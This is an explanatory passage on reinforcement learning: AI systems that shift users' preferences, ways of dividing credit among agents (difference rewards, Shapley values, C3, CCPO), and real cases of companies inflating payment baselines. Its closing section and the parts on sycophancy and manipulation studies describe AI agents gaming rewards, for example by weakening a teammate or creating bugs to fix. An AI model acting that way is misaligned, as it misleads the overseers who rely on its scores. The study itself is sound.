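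Farquhar and colleagues note that path-specific effects over more than one step cannot be identified from experiments without further assumptions. Designers can calculate these effects in a simulator, where they know the mechanisms, but a simulator of human opinion would have to model correctly how opinions change.

### Natural development and wanted influence

Natural preferences also depend on what we count as the absence of influence. A random recommender still shows people whatever its platform has, so if most of the videos are about football, users may "naturally" come to like football. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues took as their ideal a person who could see all the available content and choose freely, and they used random recommendations as a rough substitute. They propose treating departures from this reference as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of harm. This makes a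 poor reference less damaging when people review the results, but a recommender trained with the penalty will still follow the reference.

Some systems are meant to influence people. A tutor should change what pupils know, and a therapy chatbot should change how its users think. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired person to exercise. The person then has more energy and welcomes the nudges. This case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's conversion, so no objective based on that structure alone can allow the trainer's nudges and rule out the conspiracy theories.

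One reply is to leave the wanted changes out of the delicate state. A tutor could then earn credit for what pupils learn but not for making them easier to please. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Their method therefore still requires a value judgement, but a simpler one than ranking every possible set of beliefs.

Another reply, from Carroll and colleagues, is to permit a policy only if every version of the person that could arise would rate it at least as highly as inaction. This rule allows influence that all the versions welcome. But the versions often disagree, and in the cases of Bob, Derek and the personal trainer, the rule permits only inaction.

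### Long-term satisfaction and measured influence

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that users later regret. Carroll and colleagues point out that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives a system more time to gain reward from changing people. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him earns the same total reward as leaving him unchanged after two steps, and more from the third step on.

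*MONA* (2025) trains an agent only on the reward for its current step, plus an overseer's approval that takes later consequences into account. The paper proves that this agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current state, so it would still be rewarded for a reply that wins immediate approval by flattering the overseer.

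Other researchers measure influence directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) asks people to rate a belief from 0 to 100 and checks whether an AI system strengthens it or moves it across the midpoint. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people asked for everyday advice from a chatbot that, in some conversations, had a hidden incentive to steer them. Their beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points with GPT-4o, and by 15.8 points in a repeat study with 115 participants using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

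These averages count movement in either direction and include conversations without manipulation. Honest advice also changes people's minds, so the effect of the hidden incentive is only the difference between conversations with manipulation and those without it.

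## Dividing credit among actions and agents

When a football team wins 2–1, nobody can tell from the score how well the left back played. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem, whenever many agents or many actions lead to a single score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes software agents that took about 64 turns per task and whose only feedback was whether the final result worked. If an agent makes a fatal mistake at the third turn, simple training methods penalise dozens of good later actions as heavily as the mistake.

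Many solutions subtract a baseline from the shared score. Some baselines only speed up learning, while others change what the agents learn.

### Baselines in policy-gradient training

A policy assigns a probability π(a) to each action a. Policy-gradient methods try an action, observe the reward R, and change the policy's parameters in proportion to R × ∇log π(a). Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to those parameters, so ∇log π(a) points in the direction that makes the action more likely. On average, these changes point in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

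Subtracting a baseline b from R changes the average adjustment by b times the average of ∇log π(a). Since ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), that average is

sum over a of π(a) × ∇π(a)/π(a) = ∇(sum over a of π(a)) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the rate of change of their sum is zero. The baseline therefore has no effect on average, just as a fixed baseline cancels when an agent compares options. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the baseline b can be anything that does not depend on the agent's action.

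The baseline does affect the noise. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between options worth 10 and 7. A single parameter controls the choice, and ∇log π(a) is +0.5 for the better option and −0.5 for the worse one. Positive adjustments then favour the better option:

| Baseline | Adjustment after the option worth 10 | Adjustment after the option worth 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.0 | −3.5 | +0.75 |
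| 8 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| 50 | −20.0 | +21.5 | +0.75 |

Without a baseline, trying the worse option makes it more likely, and the agent learns only because trying the better option has a slightly larger effect. With a baseline of 8, every trial makes the better option more likely. A baseline of 50 makes learning much noisier. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the least noisy baseline is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared size of ∇log π(a). Here that average is 8.5, which makes both adjustments +0.75.

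A baseline that depends on the action can reverse what the agent learns. If the baseline is 9 for the better option and 5 for the worse one, the adjustments to the agent's preference for the better option are +0.5 and −1.0. Their average is −0.25, so the agent learns to prefer the worse option.

### Difference rewards

In a team, each member can have its own baseline. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) studies routers that send data through a network, and uses a road traffic example to explain the problem.

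Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where each driver's travel time is 10 times the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch, where it is 50 plus the number of cars. With three cars on each route, every driver's total travel time is 30 + 53 = 83. A new road, with a travel time of 10 plus the number of cars on it, then lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones.

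The first driver to switch has a travel time of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before, but adds a total of 28 to the other five drivers' times. If all six drivers try to minimize their own travel time, two end up on each of the three routes, and everyone's travel time is 92. Adding a road has made every driver worse off, which is known as Braess's paradox.

A difference reward is the team's result minus the result it would have had with one member's action removed or replaced:

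Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions, with member i's removed or replaced).

G is the team's score, which here is minus the total cost. For the first driver who considers switching, the figures are:

| Driver's choice | Driver's own cost | Team's score | Team's score without the driver | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the old route | 83 | −498 | −393 | −105 |
| Take the new road | 81 | −524 | −393 | −131 |

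The driver's own cost is lower on the new road, but the difference reward is higher on the old route. Switching to the new road lowers both the team's score and the difference reward by 26 points, because the subtracted score, which leaves out the driver, is the same whichever route the driver takes. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that any subtracted term a team member cannot affect cancels in this way.

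Wolpert and Tumer call one version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. In their simulations, sending each packet along its own lowest-cost path led to costs per packet up to 32% higher than with their method. Their method also almost always avoided Braess's paradox, even though its routers had only rough estimates of the costs.

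Giving every member the whole team's score as a reward would rank their options the same way but make learning slow. Suppose each of 100 members adds either 1 or −1 to the score at random. The total from the other 99 typically varies by about 10, which hides the effect of one member's choice. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that the subtraction removes some of this noise. If the contributions simply add up, it removes all of the noise.

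The guarantee holds only while the other members' actions stay fixed. If a member's action changes what the others do, the comparison has to undo those changes too. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* proves that the guarantee holds when the comparison resets everything the member affects.

### COMA's counterfactual advantage

Difference rewards usually require an extra simulation for each member, and it may be unclear which default action to use. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both problems with a method called COMA. During training, a neural network called a critic estimates Q(s, u), the total reward the team can expect if its members take the joint action u in state s. Member i's counterfactual advantage is

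Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − sum over u′ of πᵢ(u′) × Q(s, u with i's action replaced by u′).

The baseline is the average value of the actions the member could have taken, weighted by how likely its current policy is to take each one, with the other members' actions held fixed.

For example, suppose a soldier in a computer game attacks 50% of the time, holds its position 30% of the time and retreats 20% of the time. Given what its teammates are doing, the critic assigns these actions values of 10, 6 and 1. The baseline is 5 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 7, so attacking has an advantage of 3, holding −1 and retreating −6.

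This baseline depends on the soldier's policy but not on the action the soldier took, so it doesn't change the average adjustment. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where each unit could see only its surroundings. COMA performed better on average than similar methods, and its best teams were competitive with central controllers that could see the whole battle. But the critic only estimates the values, and if it overrates one action, the error does not cancel out, so an agent may learn to prefer that action.

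### When either member is enough

Suppose a team scores 1 if at least one of two guards raises the alarm, and both raise it. Removing either guard leaves the score at 1, so each has a difference reward of 0, although the team would score 0 if both were removed. This is overdetermination, as in the case of the two gunmen. If the team scored 1 only when both guards raised the alarm, each would have a difference reward of 1, and these rewards would add up to twice the team's score.

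A difference reward of zero correctly guides one guard's decision, because that guard could stay silent without any loss. Once one guard is silent, the other's difference reward rises to 1. But if raising the alarm takes a little effort and both guards respond to their zero rewards at the same time, both may fall silent.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides up the whole score. Imagine that the members join the team one at a time, and credit each with the change in the score when they join. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders:

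φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(those before i, together with i) − v(those before i)],

where v is the score a group would get on its own. Whichever guard joins first adds 1, and the other adds 0. Each guard comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- The credits add up to the team's score.
- Two members who would add the same amount to any group get equal credit.
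- A member who would add nothing to any group gets none.
- When the team's score is the sum of scores on separate tasks, a member's credit is the sum of their credits on those tasks.

The drawback is that an exact calculation needs the score of every possible group. A team of 20 has more than a million.

### Credit among donors

Members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, often measure a donation's impact by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Some have argued for using the Shapley value instead, partly because people's counterfactual impacts can add up to more than they achieved together.

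Suppose a government vaccinates 3 million children, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. Without the government there would be no vaccinations, so its counterfactual impact is 3.5 million and the charity's is 0.5 million. These add up to 4 million, although only 3.5 million children are vaccinated. The Shapley values are 3.25 million and 0.25 million, which add up to 3.5 million.

Counterfactual impact can also leave donors stuck with a worse plan. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. A joint project needs both donations and produces a benefit of 15, while each donor could instead fund a separate project that produces 10. The total benefit is:

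| | Second donor chooses joint project | Second donor chooses separate project |
|---|---|---|
| First donor chooses joint project | 15 | 10 |
| First donor chooses separate project | 10 | 20 |

Suppose two donors can each fund a separate project worth 10 or contribute to a joint project worth 15 that needs them both. If both choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. Neither gains by switching alone, since a separate project would add only 10, so they may never reach the total of 20 that two separate projects would produce. With Shapley credit, each donor gets 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both switch and the total rises to 20.

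But choosing by Shapley credit can also lower the total benefit. If the second donor's money is already committed to the joint project, the first donor still compares 7.5 with 10 and chooses a separate project, so the total is 10 instead of 15. The first donor would have chosen better by comparing counterfactual impact, which ranks one person's options correctly when nobody else will change their plans. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit afterwards, or when a group can choose its plan together.

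### Clarke payments

Difference rewards can also give people a reason to be honest. In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed charging each bidder for the loss their bid causes the others.

Suppose three residents must choose between a lift and a garden for their building. Dan would pay up to $60 to have the lift instead of the garden. Eva would pay up to $30 to have the garden instead, and Finn up to $20. If all three bid honestly, the lift wins by $60 to $50. Without Dan, Eva and Finn would get the garden, so he pays $50, the value they lose, and is still $10 better off. Neither Eva nor Finn changes the result, so they pay nothing.

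If Eva bid $45 instead of $30, the garden would win by 65 to 60. The lift would have won without her, so Dan loses $60 and Finn gains $20 because of her bid. She would pay the difference, $40, for a garden worth only $30 to her.

A bidder's gain after payment is the total value of the chosen option to everyone, with the others' values taken from their bids, minus the total value the others would have had without that bidder. The bidder cannot change the subtracted amount, so this gain is a difference reward. An honest bid maximises it because the chosen option, which has the highest total bid, then also has the highest total value calculated this way.

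Like other difference rewards, the payments are calculated for one person at a time. If Eva and Finn both bid $100, the garden wins, but neither pays anything because the garden would still have won if just one of them had not bid.

### Replacing one message

Language models increasingly work in teams, in which one model might write a plan and another carry it out. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 papers and systems up to May 2026 and found only one method that explicitly estimates the counterfactual credit of individual messages. This is C3, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, describe. It works as follows:

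1. Return to the point just before a message, and have the model write several alternatives.
2. Insert each alternative and let the rest of the team finish the task, if possible several times.
3. Credit each alternative with its average score minus the average score of the others.

For example, if one plan leads to a correct answer in 3 runs out of 4 and another in 1 out of 4, their credits are +0.5 and −0.5.

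An exact replay requires a trace, or written record of the run, that contains everything affecting what happens next. Any remaining error then comes from chance in the reruns. But if an agent has changed a live website, for example, restoring the record does not undo the change.

Records alone may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves this with an example similar to this one. Suppose an agent uses one tool on half of its tasks and another on the rest, chooses between them based on something the record leaves out, and always succeeds. The records would be the same whether the first tool would have worked on every task and the second would have failed on the first tool's tasks, or the reverse.

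Rerunning the team gives better estimates than using a trained critic to predict the result. Chen and colleagues used 16 runs per alternative as a reference. C3's rankings from 4 runs had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic's. A second set of 16 runs had a correlation of only 0.73 with the reference.

A two-agent team based on the small model Qwen3-4B and trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in the MATH500 test, with messages limited to 512 tokens (word fragments). Teams whose messages all shared one score solved 74.5%, and teams trained with a critic solved 69.3%. On three other tests, C3's advantage over the shared score was 0.1 to 2.7 points and was not statistically significant.

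Part of the large gain on MATH500 may come from learning to fit answers into 512 tokens. With a 2,048-token limit, the team solved 88.5% of problems before training and 89.5% after training with C3. At that limit, C3 needed 37% fewer training tokens than the critic method. For each problem, the team wrote two plans and four solutions to each plan, which took 10 messages. Eight separate attempts, each with its own plan, would have taken 16.

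Credit can be harder to measure in larger teams. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative opening messages twice, using separate runs. The two rankings correlated at 0.64 in a two-agent team and 0.01 in a ten-agent team. In the larger team, the opening message only restates the problem, so the alternatives hardly differ in value.

### Removing an agent

Li and colleagues' method, CCPO, measures an agent's credit by removing the agent instead of replacing its message. When a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the answer, the Thinker's credit is the score they get together minus the score the Solver gets alone.

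In tests with four models, training with CCPO raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points compared with a shared score. On the AMC23 test, CCPO was 10 points ahead with one model but 12.5 points behind with another. With a different training algorithm and another model, accuracy on MATH500 was 84.4% with CCPO and 87.0% with a shared score. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation, so the small gains are weak evidence that it works better.

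Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent gives the others an input they would not normally receive. If the removed agent supplies the plan, the comparison measures the value of having any plan at all, not the value of this plan over another. Suppose a team succeeds 80% of the time with a good plan, 70% with an average plan and 40% with no plan. CCPO credits the good plan with 40 points and the average one with 30. C3 compares each plan with other plans, so on average it gives them 10 and 0.

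Removing the agent raises both credits by 30 points without changing their order, and more runs would not reduce the shift. Chen and colleagues measured this shift on 150 problems. Among the 52 where the opening message seemed to matter most, the shift averaged 0.20 in absolute value on a scale from 0 to 1. The signed average was only +0.02, because removing the message helped on some problems and hurt on others.

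### Keeping the luck the same

When a team or agent reruns a task, the result depends partly on luck, because language models use random numbers to choose their words. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, October 2026) reduces this noise with a method called TWICE. It changes one decision by a search agent, then reuses the original random numbers for every later turn, so the two runs can be compared under the same luck.

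Suppose one search query leads to a correct answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time. If each query is run with fresh random numbers, the better query wins about 30% of comparisons, the worse one wins about 20%, and the rest are ties. If sharing the random numbers worked perfectly, the better query would win 10%, the worse one would never win, and 90% would be ties. The variance of the difference would fall from 0.495 to 0.09. In Surio and colleagues' experiments, the variance fell by 57%.

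TWICE was tested on two Qwen2.5 models trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The comparison was GRPO, a common method that gives every word in an attempt the same credit. Averaged over seven tests, TWICE raised accuracy from 37.4% to 42.7% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 46.5% for the larger one. It generated 1.7 times as much text as GRPO, but doubling the number of GRPO's attempts added only 0.7 points.

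Shared randomness accounts for part of this gain. When Surio and colleagues used fresh random numbers and kept the rest of TWICE, the smaller model scored 41.2%, which is 1.5 points lower. They also checked the credit given to 1,036 decisions by rerunning each one 128 times. Among decisions that made a noticeable difference, TWICE got the sign of the credit wrong for 6.9%, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method that used fresh random numbers.

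### Faster learning or different learning

C3 and TWICE are designed to change only the speed of learning. Both estimate how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, and the proofs show that their estimates are right on average. Zhang's survey of credit assignment also notes that shared randomness can change the variance of an estimate but not the quantity being estimated.

Faster learning can still produce a better model, because training stops after a fixed number of updates. TWICE reached GRPO's final accuracy after about 130 of its 400 updates.

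The shift that Chen and colleagues criticise in CCPO does not change the Thinker's average adjustment either. The Solver's score without a plan does not depend on which plan the Thinker wrote, so Li and colleagues can treat that score as an ordinary baseline. The shift matters more if someone uses the credits to compare agents or problems, because it varies between them.

Other parts of CCPO can change what the team learns. It rescales the Thinker's credit, which can make some problems count more than others. It also rewards the Solver for a mix of its score when working with the Thinker and its score when working alone, which might lead the Solver to rely less on the Thinker. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Solver still relied on the Thinker to some extent, since removing the Thinker after training lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points.

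Shapley credit can also change what agents learn. An agent rewarded with its Shapley value could leave a joint project, as the first donor did, even though leaving lowers the team's score.

Li and colleagues' proof assumes the Solver stays fixed while the Thinker learns, so it does not cover cases where the Thinker can make the Solver worse at working alone, which would raise the Thinker's credit without improving the team's answers.

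## Gaming a baseline that one can influence

Several public programmes pay companies for the difference they make, measured against a baseline. The programmes' records show what companies do when they can influence that baseline.

Some of the best-documented cases involve electricity. When demand is high, grid operators must run expensive power stations or risk blackouts, so some pay large customers to use less, which is called demand response. A meter measures how much power a customer used, but not how much they would have used without the payment. The operator therefore estimates this baseline from the customer's past use. If the baseline is 19 megawatts (MW) and the customer draws 16 MW, the operator pays for a reduction of 3 MW.

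### Why extra use on ordinary days can pay

A subtracted baseline affects an agent's choices if the agent can change it. A customer can raise this baseline by using more power on the days that set it. Suppose a factory normally uses 40 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day at $100 each, because a further MWh would be worth $100 to it. The value of a further MWh falls by $10 for every MWh the factory adds and rises by $10 for every MWh it gives up.

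Each month has 20 ordinary days and 5 event days, when the grid is under strain. On event days the operator pays $80 for each MWh below the baseline, which is the factory's average use on the ordinary days. The factory then has two reasons to change its behaviour:

- On an event day, each MWh costs $100 plus the $80 payment the factory gives up by using it. The factory cuts its use by 8 MWh, to 32, where a further MWh is worth $180.
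- One extra MWh on every ordinary day raises the baseline by 1 and earns 5 × $80 = $400, or $20 per ordinary day. Power then effectively costs $80, so the factory uses 42 MWh.

The operator pays for 42 − 32 = 10 MWh on each event day, although the real reduction is 8 MWh. The inflated baseline earns the factory an extra $800 a month and costs it $400, because the extra power it buys is worth less to it than the price. The factory uses 40 MWh less over the event days and 40 MWh more over the ordinary ones, so its total use does not fall and the programme only moves consumption away from the busiest days.

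The temptation to inflate the baseline grows when a few days set it for many event days. If five days set the baseline for the next 100 event days, using one extra MWh on each of the five would cost the factory $500, even if it wasted the electricity, and would earn it 100 × $80 = $8,000.

### Two paper mills in Maine

ISO New England, which runs the regional grid, had a programme much like this in 2007. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets, describes the rules in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against one mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue. A customer's electricity use on its first five business days set its baseline. Its use on later days updated the baseline, except on days when the operator accepted its offer to cut use. The minimum offer was $50 per MWh, and the market price was nearly always higher, so a customer who offered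 the minimum every day could freeze its first baseline indefinitely.

FERC found that Lincoln had inflated its baseline on purpose. The mill used about 20 MW and produced some of it with its own generator. On the five baseline days, it cut the generator's output by about 3 MW from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., the hours that counted toward the baseline, and bought the missing power from the grid for about $10,000. Its purchases rose from 16 to 19 MW, although the mill needed no more power than usual.

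Lincoln then ran the generator normally and collected payments for the apparent reduction. The first day brought in $5,015, of which Lincoln kept about 85%, so three such days would have covered its costs. Over about six months, the programme paid $445,901 for reductions that FERC found had never happened. On a few days the operator did not accept Lincoln's offers, mostly because the mill had missed a deadline, and the baseline eventually fell from 19.39 to 17.73 MW.

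The larger Rumford mill followed a plan from a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, and its managing member, Richard Silkman. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultancy, Rumford reduced its generator's output by 30 to 40 MW during the baseline days. This cost about $120,000, and the programme later paid out $3.34 million. Rumford's managers had repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultants told them it was.

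Lincoln and the consultants denied fraud. Lincoln argued that its generator was unreliable and already reduced its demand on the grid, so switching the generator off showed how much power the mill would need without it. The consultants argued that nobody could define a normal baseline for a mill whose power purchases changed from hour to hour. FERC replied that a customer only had to operate as it usually did. Both mills had paid extra to run their generators less during the hours that set the baseline, which made economic sense only as a way to raise the baseline.

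| Party | FERC's finding | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Rumford | None, because it settled first | 2013: $10 million penalty and $2.84 million repayment |
| Lincoln | Fraud: $5 million penalty and $379,016 repayment | 2016: the same sums, as claims in its bankruptcy |
| Competitive Energy Services | Fraud: $7.5 million penalty and $166,841 repayment | 2020: $708,159 penalty and $166,841 repayment |
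| Silkman | Fraud: $1.25 million penalty | 2020: $600,000 penalty |

In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford admitted that it had reduced its generation during the baseline days and had never cut its consumption in response to the programme. It neither admitted nor denied fraud. Because Rumford was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million instead of the full amount, of which $200,000 was a penalty and the rest was repayment.

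FERC went to court to enforce the other penalties. Lincoln went bankrupt while its case was pending. It also admitted the facts, but not fraud, in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), which left open how much the company would actually pay. FERC had penalized Silkman in a separate *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013). He and his firm argued that FERC had sued too late. Federal judge John Woodcock rejected that argument in *Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, but the ruling concerned only timing. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* records that the case was settled in November 2020, more than 12 years after the payments stopped.

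### Stadium lights before an emergency

Another grid operator, PJM, allowed a baseline calculated from a customer's use shortly before an event. On 24 September 2010 it declared an emergency that would begin two hours later. Witnesses then saw the lights come on at Camden Yards, a baseball stadium in Baltimore, although the home team had no game there that day.

The state agency that owned the stadium took part in PJM's programme through a company called Enerwise. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Enerwise, the agency's staff testified that the company had told them to turn on everything they could before an event. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that this made the later reduction look larger than it was. Turning everything on also added to demand just before an emergency, when the grid had the least capacity to spare.

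PJM noticed the unusual pattern and paid nothing for the extra load in 2010. Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty, spend $500,000 improving metering and control equipment, and return $20,726. The $20,726 came from a related problem in 2009, when Enerwise had promised a reduction that depended on two generators the stadium could not reliably run together. Enerwise accepted the stated facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation.

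### How common was it?

These are only the cases that somebody noticed, so we cannot tell from them how many customers inflated their baselines. In *Money for Nothing?*, Chen and Kleit (2016) looked for signs of baseline inflation among all 71 customers that took part in PJM's programme in the Philadelphia area between January 2010 and August 2011. The average baseline rose by 15%, while peak demand in the area rose by only 1% to 2%.

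Some small customers left during the first winter, which would raise the average baseline without any manipulation. But when Chen and Kleit compared customers with their own earlier records, baselines still rose with experience. Each additional 1,000 hours of participation was associated with an increase of about 0.9 MW in a customer's baseline, and the average baseline was 11.8 MW.

A company can also profit without using any extra power. Suppose a shipyard uses 100 MWh an hour on Mondays and Tuesdays, when it makes steel, and 60 on the other weekdays, when it assembles ships. If it offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, its baseline comes from the steelmaking days, and it is paid for cutting 40 MWh an hour that it never intended to use.

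Weather creates similar opportunities, because on a mild day after a hot spell the baseline is high and expected use is low. Prices are usually lower on such days, so a customer responding only to prices would have less reason to take part. Chen and Kleit found that new participants avoided these days but experienced ones favored them. They put the turning point at about 500 hours of participation, or roughly three months, based on one of their statistical models, but the coefficients in two others imply only 12 to 14 hours.

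This evidence is consistent with widespread baseline inflation, but it doesn't show what share of customers inflated their baselines or how much they gained. Chen and Kleit could not see how much power customers used on ordinary days, or what they would have used on event days without the programme. These customers also gained experience over time, so if their use grew for another reason, the growth could be mistaken for learning.

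### Forests and waste gas

The developer of a forest-protection project predicts how much forest would disappear without it, and can sell one carbon credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that the avoided loss would have released. West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, compared each of 26 projects in six countries with a weighted mix of unprotected areas chosen to resemble it.

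Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen of the projects were expected to produce 89 million credits, but West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million, about 6%, corresponded to real reductions. Mitchard and colleagues disputed the result, arguing that the comparison areas were poorly matched and the forest-loss data unsuitable.

A forecast can be too high even if the developer chose it honestly. If a new law slows deforestation across a whole region, for example, a project whose forecast is based on earlier years would get credit for the change. But the old rules gave developers some choice of method and comparison region, and a higher forecast earned them more credits. In 2023 Verra, the largest organisation that certifies such projects, introduced rules that take this choice away. It now forecasts deforestation for a whole region and divides the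 total among areas according to their risk.

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, and could earn credits in the United Nations' carbon markets by destroying it. The markets counted HFC-23 as 11,700 times as powerful as carbon dioxide. Suppose a plant normally makes 20 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, but runs its process less efficiently and makes 30. Destroying the extra 10 tonnes would earn 117,000 credits. None of that gas would reach the atmosphere, but buyers could use the credits to justify 117,000 tonnes of their own emissions.

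*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that every Russian project abating these gases increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the extra gas.

### Three different failures

| Failure | Examples | What the company changes |
|---|---|---|
| Raising one's own baseline | Paper mills, stadium | Its behaviour while someone measures the baseline |
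| Choosing a favourable forecast | Shipyard, some forest projects | Only the comparison |
| Creating a problem to be paid for solving it | Waste-gas plants | The situation that needs fixing |

A perfect estimate of what would have happened without the programme would leave the mills and the shipyard with nothing to gain from gaming the baseline. The waste-gas plants are harder to deal with, because they did destroy the gas. If the default action is to make 30 tonnes and release them, a plant that destroys them deserves credit for 30 tonnes. To remove the incentive to make extra gas, the baseline must also undo the plant's decision to make it. The stepwise inaction baseline would not do this, however accurate it was, because it covers only what would happen if the plant skipped its latest step.

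### What the remedies cost

An operator could use a control group by asking a random half of its customers to cut their use each time and taking the other half as the baseline. A factory that raised its own use while in the control group would then mostly increase other factories' payments. But this works better for measuring a programme than for paying its members. Suppose 100 factories each cut their use by 8 MWh when asked, and each one's daily use typically varies by 10 MWh. Comparing two groups of 50 would measure the average reduction to within about 2 MWh, but one factory's reduction would be too hard to distinguish from its normal variation. The programme must also not affect the control group. If loggers move from a protected forest to a neighbouring one used for comparison, the project looks better even though just as many trees are cut down.

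**Baselines fixed in advance.** A baseline taken from records made before anyone knew about the programme would be much harder to inflate. New England's rule also kept baselines fixed, but only after customers had learned how to set them. An early baseline would also go out of date. Lincoln started using a larger generator in January 2008, so even with an uninflated baseline from the previous July, some of the new generator's output would have been counted as a response to the programme. Companies that expect their use to fall anyway also have the most reason to join.

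**Baselines set by others.** Verra's new rules stop a developer from choosing its own forecast, but whoever sets a baseline usually knows less than the company it applies to. Suppose an operator's baselines are right on average, with half 5 MWh too high and half 5 MWh too low. Customers who plan no reduction will join only if their baseline is too high. The operator then pays each of them for a 5 MWh reduction that never happened.

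**Payment on outcomes.** Chen and Kleit suggest that regulators focus more on charging customers what power actually costs at the time. If the factory in the earlier example paid $180 per MWh on event days, it would make the same 8 MWh cut and have no reason to use more on ordinary days. Its bill would rise by 5 × 32 × $80 = $12,800 a month. The operator could return a fixed $16,000, which is $80 for each of the 40 MWh the factory used to consume on each of the five event days. The factory would then come out $3,200 ahead, the same amount it would have earned from an uninflated baseline. But someone still has to choose the fixed sum, and it can go out of date like any other baseline.

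A government can require factories to destroy their waste gas, and an international agreement has required this since 2020 where practicable. The factories then bear the cost and gain nothing from making more of the gas. Paying owners for every hectare of standing forest would also need no forecast, but most of the money might go to forests that nobody was going to cut down.

Operators can also keep a flawed baseline and make it harder to exploit. In February 2008, ISO New England raised its minimum offer from $50 to $121 per MWh so that offers would succeed less often and baselines would adjust. Penalties also deter some manipulation, but they depend on someone noticing it and being able to prove it.

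### When the lesson applies to a trained agent

Companies already want money and can read the rules, but an agent trained by reward might never discover how to game a baseline. The same failures therefore become likely only if several conditions hold.

First, the agent must be able to change the baseline used in its score. Li and colleagues' Thinker would do this if it made the Solver worse at working alone.

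Training must also connect the early loss with the later reward. The mills spent money for five days before they earned anything. An agent trained only on the reward for its current step would not learn to accept such a loss, although it might still learn to turn the lights on if the measurement and the payment fell within the same step.

The agent must then find the strategy, by planning or by trying it during training. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so the agent does not need to understand the baseline or intend to deceive anyone. The gain must also outweigh any penalty, and the scoring rule must stay in place long enough for the agent to learn from it.

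An agent can choose a favourable forecast only if it can influence which comparison its designers use or which tasks count. An agent that must complete every task it receives, against a baseline its designers have already fixed, cannot do what the shipyard did. To gain by creating problems, an agent needs only to be able to make things worse and earn credit for repairing them. A coding agent rewarded for each bug it fixes could do this if it also wrote the code.
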